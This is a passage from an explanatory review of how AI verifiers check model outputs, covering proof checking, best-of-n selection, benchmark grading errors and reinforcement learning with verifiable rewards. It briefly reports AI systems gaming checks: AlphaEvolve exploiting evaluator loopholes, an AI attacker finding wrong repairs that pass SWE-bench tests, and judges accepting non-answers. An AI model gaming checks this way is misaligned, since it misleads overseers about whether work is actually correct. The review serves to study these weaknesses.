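| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0% | 49% | 29% |

Nano has the largest raw gap, because 39% of its verdicts were right and none of its answers were. But a coin flip would have gotten 50% of the verdicts right, so the gap isn't evidence that Nano is a good verifier. Part of the raw gap also reflects willingness to answer, because Nano declined to answer most questions about the less-covered events, while no model ever declined to give a verdict.

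More reasoning didn't help the models recall facts, and it made the GPT models more likely to accept an answer. At medium effort, Mini accepted 91% of right answers but rejected only 43% of wrong ones.

A final test used the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the stated position in a neighbouring week than another song from the top ten. Davidson and colleagues see this as a sign of the multi-verse state in commercial models. It could also be ordinary confusion about dates, especially for Gemini 3 Flash, which erred about equally towards earlier and later weeks.

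The paper suggests that the gap had closed in Song and colleagues' trivia result because their models had been trained on enough text about those facts. The source of the wrong answers may matter as much. Song and colleagues had each model judge its own mistakes, which it presumably already found plausible, while Davidson and colleagues made most of their wrong answers by altering right ones. A model may recognise a fact that someone else proposes and still be unable to catch its own errors.

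### Strong provers that accept invalid proofs

A verifier has more to check in a mathematical proof than in a factual claim, because it can follow the argument line by line. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 AI-written proofs for problems ranging from undergraduate courses to doctoral qualifying exams. Experts judged whether each proof was valid and located the errors, and the researchers then asked leading models to do the same.

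The true-positive rate is the share of valid proofs a model accepts, and the true-negative rate is the share of invalid proofs it rejects. The main score, balanced F1, is the harmonic mean of the two, so a model can't do well by accepting everything. In the stricter version, a verdict counts only if the model's reasons agree with the experts'. The best model on this version, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 65.1 out of 100.

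| Model | Undergraduate problems proved | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 64.5% | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0% | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |

Claude Opus 4.8 was the second-best prover on the undergraduate problems, as graded by a verifier that Kong and colleagues trained, but when checking proofs it accepted 62% of the invalid ones. Filtering proofs with it would still help a little. If half of a set of proofs were valid, about 61% of those it accepted would be valid, compared with about 75% of those GPT-5.5 accepted.

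These proofs were unusually hard to judge, because Kong and colleagues kept only those on which a smaller model's verdicts varied across several checks. The results therefore probably understate how well the models would judge ordinary proofs. Some of the disagreement with the experts was also about how strict to be. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, often about steps that mathematicians conventionally leave out.

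On 31 doctoral-level problems used in both the proving and the checking tests, models that were better at proving were also better at rejecting invalid proofs, with a rank correlation of 0.78. The correlation between proving and the overall checking score was only 0.21, because the better provers also tended to reject more valid proofs.

The benchmark also shows how much a verifier gains from what Kim calls privileged information. Kong and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, which was among the worst verifiers in the main test, to compare each model's reasons with the experts'. When it was given the experts' analysis, its grades matched human grades 96.7% of the time.

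### Hard problems and strong generators

A verifier's accuracy also depends on what it judges. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to problems in maths, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, without an answer key. They measured a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it.

On harder problems, verifiers rejected more correct answers, while their ability to catch wrong ones showed no steady trend. They seem to reject correct answers because they often solve the problem themselves and compare the results, which makes checking as hard as producing. When a verifier's own solution is wrong, it rejects a correct answer for disagreeing. Zhou and colleagues found such mistakes in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems.

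The generator's strength mainly affected how often verifiers caught wrong answers. On maths, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak generator, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from a strong one, Qwen3-32B. Weak models contradict themselves and make obvious slips, whereas a strong model that makes an early mistake tends to reason consistently from it. So as generators improve, the errors that remain are the ones verifiers are most likely to miss.

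Models that were better at solving problems were generally better verifiers, but the link depended on difficulty. On problems of medium difficulty, verification improved almost linearly with problem-solving ability. On hard maths problems, verifiers levelled off at about 65% balanced accuracy (the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates), however well they could solve problems.

A good verifier therefore helps weaker generators most. On a set of fairly easy maths problems, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model was 10.3 points more accurate than the 9-billion one, but only 2.5 points more accurate after GPT-4o had filtered both models' answers. Filtering the strongest generators' answers gained at most about 10 points, whether the verifier was GPT-4o or a much smaller model.

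### Models judging their own work

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models on nine sets of problems and found that models gained least from judging their own answers and most when the verifier came from a different model family. Its measure of gain matches Song and colleagues' gap when verdicts are yes or no. Verifiers also accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the generator's.

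Training models to reason made them better judges of other families' answers but reduced what they gained from judging their own. Lu and colleagues suspect that such models already check their work as they go. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from two older families. These phrases are weak evidence of real checking. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses that found most such passages have little effect on the final answer.

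A verifier from another company is a better choice, but its errors aren't independent. In Davidson and colleagues' basketball test, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 both accepted the false score in 17% of cases, more than twice as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether training a model to solve problems makes it better at checking solutions, and the reverse. They trained three small Qwen2.5 models on maths, rewarding some copies for right answers and others for correct verdicts on their own answers. Training to solve problems raised the smallest model's accuracy at judging another model's solutions only from 45.6% to 46.0%. Training to judge answers raised it to 62.3% and made the model about as good at solving problems as the copy trained to solve them.

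The paper concludes that better generation doesn't bring better verification, but its largest model is an exception. Training that model to answer improved its judgement by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points gained from training it to judge. The experiments stop at 7 billion parameters, so they can't show which pattern holds for larger models.

### How much depends on the prompt

Some apparent limits on a model's judgement come from its instructions. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, gave six models proofs of olympiad problems that human experts had graded. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for a small open model, Qwen3.5-35B, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A single prompt had a larger effect than this difference between models. Instructions to grade strictly, step by step, lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27.3%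 by leading it to reject correct proofs.

The smaller models were also less consistent when they judged the same proof repeatedly. In the errors Naik and colleagues examined, a model would either repeat the proof's faulty reasoning and approve it, or fill in a missing step without saying so and approve the repaired version. One prompt made use of the second habit by telling the model to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

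Combining prompts worked better than using any one of them alone. The final method called the model 12 times with eight different prompts, and accepted a proof if at least eight of the calls accepted it. On one of the datasets, this raised Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2%, on a par with the leading models. The model could already find many of the errors, but it needed several different prompts to do so. Running 12 checks on each proof also removed some of the saving expected from premise 1.

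The studies mostly agree on how the type of task matters. Lu and colleagues found larger gains on maths, sudoku and logic puzzles than on questions of fact, which fits Song and colleagues' results for models large enough to apply the rules. The gap between checking and producing is therefore most robust when a capable model can work through an answer that came from a different, preferably weaker, model. Models also consistently become able to verify facts before they can produce them, but this gap lasts only while a model has read a moderate amount about a fact. A model's gain from judging its own answers is the least dependable, since it varies with size and prompt and shrinks with the training that makes the model better at solving problems. There are no comparable measurements for aesthetic judgement, because nobody has an objective score to compare the verdicts with.

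## Using a verifier to pick answers and to grade benchmarks

Developers can use a verifier without changing the generator, either to pick one answer from many or to grade models on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems with a score. False positives are the main problem when picking answers, but false negatives can matter just as much in grading.

### How often an accepted answer is right

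If one try by the generator is right with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent tries is right is:

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Now let t be the verifier's true-positive rate and f its false-positive rate. A single try gives a right answer that the verifier accepts with probability pt, and a wrong answer that it accepts with probability (1 − p)f. The share of accepted answers that are right, known as the precision, is therefore:

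precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones:

| Generator's success rate | Chance that 250 tries include a right answer | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% | 67% |
| 1% | 92% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 22% | 2% |

In the middle row, 250 tries contain on average 2.5 right answers and 247.5 wrong ones. The verifier accepts about 2 right answers and 12 wrong ones. At least one of the 250 tries is almost certainly right, but an accepted answer picked at random will usually be wrong.

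Sampling until the verifier accepts an answer doesn't make that answer more likely to be right. Each try has the same chances, so the probability that the accepted answer is right is still pt / (pt + (1 − p)f), however many tries it took. At a success rate of 1%, the first acceptance takes 17 tries on average. A larger budget only makes the system more likely to return an answer.

An acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f, which is 18 here, so odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99. Reaching 90% precision would take a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, a fiftieth of the current rate. Accepting every right answer instead of 90% of them would raise precision only from 15% to 17%.

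The two rates also vary with the difficulty of the problem. Gupta and Joshi cite figures from Zhou and colleagues in which verifiers rejected 0.6% of right answers on the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% on the hardest quarter. Precision therefore tends to fall faster on hard problems than the table suggests.

If a verifier returns a score, the system can instead use best-of-n, which takes the highest-scoring of n answers. More samples can then raise precision, but only if the very highest scores go to right answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result that the accuracy best-of-n can reach depends on how the verifier behaves when its false-positive rate is close to zero. Experiments with few samples can't show this dependence.

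### Training a verifier to rank solutions

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues built a verifier to pick the best of 100 generated solutions to a problem. They had the generator write 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each one correct or incorrect based on its final answer, and trained the verifier to predict the label.

Pairing a large generator with a small verifier worked much better than the reverse. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the verifier was relying on fairly crude signs of a bad solution instead of checking it thoroughly. They also got better results by taking a vote among several of the top-ranked solutions. This worked best with the top three to five of 100 solutions, and with about the top 30 of 3,200.

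A solution can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, so labelling by the final answer can mark a flawed solution as correct. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people judge individual steps, which produced about 800,000 labels across 75,000 solutions. Their verifier estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the estimates, so a ten-step solution scores about 60% if each step is 95% likely to be correct.

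Labelers' time was the main expense, so the team mostly showed them solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current verifier. Each of these must have contained a mistake that the verifier had missed. In a smaller experiment, the team estimated that labels on solutions chosen this way were 2.6 times as useful as labels on solutions chosen at random.

The step-by-step verifier picked a correct answer for 78.2% of a representative set of 500 competition problems. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, which the model couldn't have seen in training, the verifier scored 72.9% when choosing among 100 solutions, compared with 63.8% for a verifier trained on final answers and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer.

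Those two verifiers were trained on different solutions, so the comparison was uneven. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated it with smaller models and identical solutions, labelled by their large verifier instead of by people, and step-by-step labels still produced better verifiers. The labels don't seem to need to be perfect, since Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of the step-by-step labels in the published dataset are wrong.

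### Right answers that nobody can find

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled much more, with up to 10,000 tries per problem. They estimated coverage by drawing N samples, counting the correct ones and calculating the share of all possible groups of k samples that included at least one correct answer. If two of ten samples are correct, for example, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain neither, so the coverage for five tries (pass@5) is 78%.

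Coverage rises quickly and levels off for a single problem, but it keeps climbing for a whole set because each problem has its own success rate and every increase in the budget lets the model solve harder ones. When Brown and colleagues plotted coverage against the logarithm of the number of samples, it often grew almost in a straight line. Exceptions included the Pythia models, which solved none of the programming-contest problems in 10,000 tries.

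On competition maths, the coverage of a small Llama 3 model rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried three ways of picking out the right answers without a key: the most common answer, the answer a learned verifier scored highest, and a vote weighted by the verifier's scores. Over the same range, the biggest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

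Voting fails here because the most common answer can be wrong. If 30% of a model's answers to a problem are right and 40% agree on the same wrong number, drawing more samples only makes the wrong number more certain to win. The right answers mostly weren't lucky guesses, so there was valid reasoning that the learned verifier could detect. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions to grade-school math problems whose final answers matched the key, and found valid reasoning in more than 90% of them, including most of those for problems the model rarely solved.

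Results were much better where software could do the checking. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs from public software projects, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% with one try per bug and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one try. Repeated tries could also save money. Five tries per bug with DeepSeek's model fixed 29.6% for about $11 in total, while one try per bug with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51.

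The 56% should be treated with some caution, because Brown and colleagues used the benchmark's own tests both to pick the winning attempt and to grade it. If even 1% of a model's attempts at a fault were wrong but passed the tests, 250 attempts would have a 92% chance of including at least one of these, and the benchmark would then count the fault as fixed. The tests also came with each fault's eventual repair, so a developer working on a new fault wouldn't have them.

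### When more samples make things worse

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used one set of tests to pick programs and a stricter set to grade them. The programming tasks came from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short problems for which other researchers had written many extra tests. Stroebl and colleagues sampled programs from a model until one passed the original tests, then used the extra tests to check whether it was correct.

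In one task, the program had to return only the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

Weaker models produced more of these false positives, which limits how much repeated sampling can improve their accuracy. Suppose 80% of a weak model's accepted programs are correct, and a strong model is right 85% of the time on its first try. The weak model can't catch up, however many samples it draws. Stroebl and colleagues found several models that could not have matched a single try by GPT-4o even with an infinite sampling budget.

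They then weighed the harm from wrong programs against the benefit from correct ones. If a wrong program does c times as much harm as a correct one does good, using an accepted program is worthwhile only when its chance of being correct is above c/(1 + c), which is 80% when c is 4. At that value, stopping after at most five tries was best for all four models they plotted, even when computing was free. At higher values of c, making no attempts was sometimes best.

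The precision for a single problem doesn't depend on the number of tries, but the overall precision does, because some problems are harder than others. A model solves the easy ones within a few tries, so the later tries all go to problems it rarely solves, where most accepted programs are wrong. The effect was strong for some models, such as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and more gradual for others. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

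The estimated size of the problem depends on how accurate the extra tests are. Stroebl and colleagues point out that if some wrong programs pass the extra tests too, the true gap is larger. But the extra tests can also be too strict, since some tasks don't specify what to do with unusual input such as an empty list. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of MBPP in which only about half of the programs flagged as false positives turned out to be wrong on inspection. The ceiling exists for any verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers, but it may be higher than these experiments suggest.

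### Combining many weak verifiers

If one acceptance multiplies the odds by 18, two acceptances from verifiers with independent errors multiply them by 324. In the earlier example with a 1% success rate, the second acceptance would raise the precision from 15% to 77%. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, used this idea to build Weaver, a system that combines 33 open models, some trained to score answers and others prompted to judge them.

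Averaging the scores works poorly because some of the verifiers are much worse than others. Weaver gives the better ones more weight. It estimates which are better mostly from how often they agree with each other, and it hardly uses an answer key.

A simplified case shows how this is possible. Suppose half of the answers are right, and three verifiers, A, B and C, make independent errors and are each equally accurate on right and wrong answers. A and B agree on 74% of the answers, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Let a and b be the probabilities that A and B are correct. They agree when both are correct or both are mistaken, so ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) = 0.74. The other two pairs give similar equations. If all three verifiers are better than chance, the only solution is that A is 90% accurate, B 80% and C 70%.

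Weaver solves a larger version of this problem, after turning every score into a yes or no and dropping the least useful verifiers. It needs correct labels for about 1% of the questions to estimate how often the generator is right. In the version of the paper dated August 2026, the average results on four sets of maths, science and general-knowledge questions were:

| Method | Questions answered correctly |
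|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, first answer | 68.4% |
| Highest average score from ten scoring models | 69.1% |
| Most common of 100 answers | 72.2% |
| Weaver, choosing among 100 answers | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier, choosing among 100 answers | 91.9% |
| OpenAI's o3-mini, first answer | 86.7% |

Saad-Falcon and colleagues call the 4.2 points between Weaver and a perfect verifier the generation-verification gap. Song and colleagues defined the gap differently, as the amount a model gains by filtering its answers.

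Weaver shows that the failures Brown and colleagues saw were partly due to the particular verifiers they used, though the two papers used different generators and mostly different questions. The last few points are hard to interpret because three of the four question sets are multiple-choice. A model that guessed at random among four options would almost always hit the right one within 100 tries, so some of even a perfect verifier's score would come from lucky guesses.

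The assumption of independent errors is also false in practice. If two verifiers make the same mistakes, their agreement makes both look more accurate than they are. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models acting as judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes. In Weaver's tests, each added verifier helped less than the one before, and the system struggled on a very hard maths exam where few of the candidate answers were right.

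Running 33 verifiers on 100 answers takes 3,300 checks per question, which can take far more computing than writing the answers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore trained a small, 400-million-parameter model to imitate Weaver's combined score. It kept more than 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computing needed for verification by up to 99.97%. However, the model has to be trained separately for each task, on Weaver's scores for similar questions.

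### AlphaEvolve's guess-and-check loop

In all of these methods the tries are independent, so a good attempt does nothing to improve the next one. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, feeds its best attempts back to the generator. Wei calls it a very clever form of guess-and-check. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, describe the loop:

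1. The user describes the problem, supplies a simple starting program and writes an evaluator, which is a fixed piece of code that runs any candidate program and gives it a score.
2. A language model receives some of the best programs so far and writes altered versions of them.
3. The evaluator runs and scores the new programs.
4. The higher-scoring programs become the material for the next round.

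The language model's weights never change, but its chance of success rises from round to round because it starts from better programs. The coverage formula for independent tries therefore doesn't apply. The evaluator must also show which of two failed attempts came closer, not just accept or reject each one.

One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side length 1. A program can easily measure the outer hexagon and check that the others fit inside without overlapping. Wei points out that nobody needs the solution to work for any other problem, though machine learning normally treats a solution that works for only one problem as a failure.

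Running a language model takes much longer than scoring one arrangement of hexagons, so Georgiev and colleagues usually asked the model to write programs that search for better arrangements. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best arrangement found so far, so one call to the model can lead to millions of quick checks.

Across 67 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most, improved on it in several cases and fell short in others. Google DeepMind (2025) had already announced that the system had found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. The white paper *AlphaEvolve* lists improvements to 14 matrix-multiplication algorithms. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the company has since used the system's algorithms across its own infrastructure.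 Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) note in an update that Google Cloud made the system generally available in July 2026.

Much of the skill is in writing the evaluator. In one problem, the goal is to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. Counting touching pairs gives no credit for pairs that nearly touch, so Georgiev and colleagues scored the distances between cylinders instead, and the search went better.

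The system also found loopholes. Some problems require a function to be positive everywhere, but an evaluator can test it only at certain points, so a program can earn a high score with a function that dips below zero between those points. This happened without any training, because the loop kept whatever scored well.

A high score from an evaluator can be evidence that an answer is correct without proving it. One example is a problem about Kakeya sets, which are sets of points in a finite grid that contain a line in every direction. Mathematicians want a recipe that makes these sets as small as possible for grids of every prime size, but the evaluator could test a recipe on only a limited number of primes. In three dimensions, one AI system proved that a recipe worked, and another translated the proof into Lean. In four and five dimensions the proofs were too hard to translate, so the mathematicians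 had to check them by hand.

Estimates of the human work involved vary. Georgiev and colleagues report that setting up a problem took at most a few hours on average. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who use AlphaEvolve, describes experts working for many months to discover the constraints that would steer it towards valid solutions. Those months seem to include working out what to ask for, whereas the few hours cover setting up a problem that somebody has already stated. Running the search can cost very little. On one problem, Georgiev and colleagues beat the best published bound with a few dollars' worth of calls to a cheap language model.

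### Errors in benchmark scores

A benchmark reports the share of answers that its verifier accepts. In the notation used above:

measured score = pt + (1 − p)f

Every false negative therefore lowers the score, and false negatives can also change the ranking. Suppose model A is right 80% of the time and model B 75%, and the checker accepts no wrong answers. If it accepts 86% of A's right answers and 95% of B's, because B formats them more conventionally, A scores 69% and B 71%.

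Differences of this size are realistic. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi collected, at least 99% of the maths answers that rule-based checkers accepted were correct, but on average the checkers recognised only 86–93% of correct answers. On general science questions, they recognised 35–58% of correct answers. Another study found that 38.5% of the 226,000 answers a checker had rejected were correct.

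Small choices in the software cause many of these errors. One audit rewrote correct answers in ways that provably didn't change their value and ran them through four configurations of widely used checkers. The most lenient accepted 95.2% of the rewrites and the strictest 53.8%. Spaces and punctuation caused almost all of one configuration's failures. The audit also found a rare false positive in an answer checker, which accepted results that were off by one if the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

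Model judges handle unusual formats better but can accept text that contains no answer at all. In one study, researchers submitted a single symbol or a stock opening phrase instead of a solution. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted these 80.6% of the time and GPT-4o 14.6%.

Test suites have a different weakness, in that they check only the behaviour somebody thought to test. When researchers gave HumanEval 80 times as many tests, models' scores fell by up to 28.9%. They also found that about 11% of the benchmark's reference solutions were wrong.

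SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened set of software repairs, has similar gaps. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, an AI attacker looked for wrong repairs that would pass the tests and found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. This is the share of tasks whose tests can be fooled, and the share of ordinary wrong repairs that pass could be much lower. Having a language model write better tests is not a simple fix, because 61.9% of such tests in the same audit were defective and rejected even the reference repair.

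Tests can be unreliable in other ways. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite had tests that could pass the same code on one run and fail it on another, although leaving those tasks out barely changed their results. They also ran the tests in CodeContests, a set of competition problems, on solutions that the dataset lists as correct, and for 35 of 122 problems at least one solution failed. Some tests accepted only one output where the problem allowed several, and others used input that the problem didn't allow.

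In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value. According to a page on the benchmark by the research group Epoch AI, some of the problems were in models' training data, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The two faults make each other worse, because a test that requires details of the original repair favors models that have memorized it over models that find a different one.

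Cognition, which makes AI coding agents, launched a benchmark called FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. The benchmark uses another standard, grading a change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it (adopt it into the project). Maintainers can object to faults that tests don't measure, such as code that works but will be hard to modify later. But their judgement also varies, as METR's study showed.

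### What a Lean proof guarantees

Lean comes closest to a verifier without false positives, but an error in the formal statement can still make a benchmark unreliable. Suppose a benchmark asks for a proof that no number x satisfies 1/x = 0. In ordinary mathematics this is true, because division by zero is undefined. In Lean's main mathematical library, however, every division must have a result, and 1/0 equals 0 by convention. So x = 0 satisfies the equation, which makes the formal version of the claim false and impossible for any model to prove.

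The same convention can make a task too easy. If a careless translation requires a proof that some number satisfies 1/x = 0, a model can answer "zero" and Lean will accept it. Every step is correct, but the result isn't a fact about ordinary division. The first kind of fault lowers every model's score, while this one raises the score of any model that uses the shortcut.

The audit of five formal benchmarks that Gupta and Joshi cite reported 4,833 findings, including both kinds of fault. Translation into formal statements also causes problems when AI does it. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that translates a model's answers this way and then looks for proofs. Only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right.

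Lean still saves a lot of work, because the statement is usually much shorter than the proof. A mathematician who trusts Lean can skip hundreds of pages of argument and read only the statement and the definitions it uses. Software can also help check part of the statement. For example, if its assumptions contradict each other, someone can prove the contradiction in Lean. The audit confirmed 398 of its findings mechanically. But Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches the problem's intended meaning, so a person still has to compare it with the original question.

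## Using a verifier as the reward in training

Choosing the best of many samples leaves the generator unchanged, so the next question takes just as much sampling. According to premise 2, developers can also use an easy, accurate check to train the generator to give good answers on the first try. The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

### One training step

Suppose a model answers a maths question eight times, and a program that compares the final answers with a key accepts two. Accepted answers get a reward of 1 and rejected answers get 0. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), compares each reward with the rest of the group:

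advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each accepted answer therefore gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each rejected answer gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

The training program then calculates how a small change to each of the model's weights would affect the probability of each answer. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, write the basic update as:

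change in weights = learning rate × group average of (advantage × gradient of the answer's log-probability)

This makes the two accepted answers more likely and the six rejected ones less likely. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so an unnecessary step in an accepted solution is rewarded as much as the step that solved the problem. Only repetition over many answers can separate useful steps from unnecessary ones.

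The advantages depend on how many of the eight answers pass:

| Answers accepted | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none accepted | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none rejected |

If all eight answers fail, or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the group. This happens often. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time fails all eight tries in 92% of groups. Gupta and Joshi note that one variant of GRPO filters such groups out.

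Rad and colleagues calculate how fast a model learns a single question when the verifier makes no mistakes. The rate of improvement is proportional to (s(1 − s))^(3/2), where s is the current success rate. Learning is therefore about 127 times faster at a success rate of 50% than at 1%, and it never starts at a success rate of zero. In practice, a model can start to learn a question it always fails, because it uses the same weights for all questions and practice on easier ones may help with harder ones.

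GRPO also has two ways to limit how much training changes the model. Training programs often reuse a batch of answers for several updates, so a rule called clipping ignores any update that would move a probability too far from its value when the model wrote the answer. A separate penalty grows as the model drifts from a reference copy.

An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model, often about as large as the generator, to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, which saves a lot of memory and computation. In *DeepSeekMath*, training with GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 82.9% to 88.2% on grade-school maths and from 46.8% to 51.7% on competition maths.

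### Tülu 3 and DeepSeek-R1

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, gave RLVR its name. Developers had previously used reinforcement learning mostly with a reward model, a learned verifier that imitates people's preferences. Lambert and colleagues replaced it with a function that gives 10 points to a verifiably correct answer and 0 to any other. Their 29,946 prompts were about half maths problems with answer keys and half instructions with constraints that a program can check. They used PPO, and applied it as the last stage of training, to models that had already had a lot of practice. The scores before and after RLVR were:

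| Test | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 42.0% → 43.7% | 62.3% → 63.0% | 59.9% → 67.3% |
| Grade-school maths | 84.3% → 87.6% | 93.5% → 93.5% | 94.2% → 95.5% |
| Checkable instructions | 81.1% → 82.4% | 82.6% → 83.2% | 85.0% → 86.0% |

Most of these gains are small. Some runs of the smallest model reached 89.4% on grade-school maths but tended to do worse on other tests. Adding a reward model's score to the exact reward didn't help and made the results noisier.

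The Chinese company DeepSeek got a much larger effect. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with GRPO directly from a base model, without first training it on worked solutions. The reward gave equal weight to correctness, meaning a correct final answer or a program that passed its tests, and to format, meaning that the reasoning and the answer were in the right places. On AIME 2024, an American maths competition, training raised the share of problems the model solved in one try from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the share to 86.7%.

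R1-Zero's training shows why checking has to be quick. At each of the 10,400 steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers in all. A person spending one minute on each answer would need roughly 44 working years to check them.

During training the answers grew longer, and the model increasingly rechecked its steps and tried alternatives. None of this was rewarded directly. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the final model, R1, DeepSeek added several stages, starting with training on a few thousand readable examples. The first stage lowered the AIME score to 59.0%, and later ones raised it to 79.8%.

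The gap between Tülu 3's gains and R1-Zero's doesn't measure the quality of their verifiers, because R1-Zero started at 15.6% before reinforcement learning and used a much larger training run. R1-Zero's success made the method standard, and Gupta and Joshi's October 2026 survey reports that most open reasoning models rely on RLVR.

### AlphaProof and an exact proof checker

An answer key used as a reward doesn't check the reasoning, and someone has to know the answer already. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, avoids both problems by writing its proofs in Lean.

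According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the main obstacle to training AlphaProof was a shortage of problems written in Lean, because translating them by hand is very slow. Google DeepMind trained a version of its Gemini model to translate about a million problems, ranging from middle-school exercises to olympiad questions. AlphaProof's general training drew on 80 million formal problems. It searched for proofs, and Lean checked whether they were valid.

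Bad translations matter less in training than in a benchmark. If the translator changes a problem's meaning, Lean still checks proofs of the new problem correctly, and AlphaProof can learn from it as long as it isn't trivial or impossible.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continues to train after it has seen the question. It trains on the problem and a set of variants, and Lean again supplies the reward. Unlike AlphaEvolve, AlphaProof changes its own weights as it works on the problem. Using an answer key for this kind of training would be pointless, since the answer to the problem would already be known.

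AlphaProof was the first AI system to reach medal level in a top mathematics competition. *Nature* published the method in 2025, and later work on open theorem provers, such as *NanoProof* (2026), cites it.

### Verifier's law

Wei generalises from cases like these. "Verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A task is verifiable to the extent that it meets five conditions:

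1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. Low noise: the verdict follows the solution's real quality closely.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank many solutions to one problem, not just pass or fail them.

GRPO shows why most of these conditions matter. Nobody could mark 5.3 million answers unless checking were fast and scalable. The fifth condition, a continuous score, matters most on hard problems, because eight failed attempts with different scores would still have different advantages. Wei concedes that most benchmarks score each answer only as pass or fail, and suggests averaging over many examples to get a continuous score. That average can be used to compare two models, but not to rank eight failed attempts at the same problem.

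Wei's main evidence is that most benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But Wei also says that a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. If so, researchers mostly measure progress on checkable tasks, and solved benchmarks are weak evidence of how fast AI is improving at other tasks.

### Whether progress follows checkability

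DeepSeek's scores allow a rough comparison within one company. Software repairs can be checked automatically, but the tests run slowly, so DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on them. On a test of real software bugs, R1-Zero fixed 43.2% and R1 fixed 49.2%, which *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges was no great improvement on an earlier model. This fits Wei's second condition.

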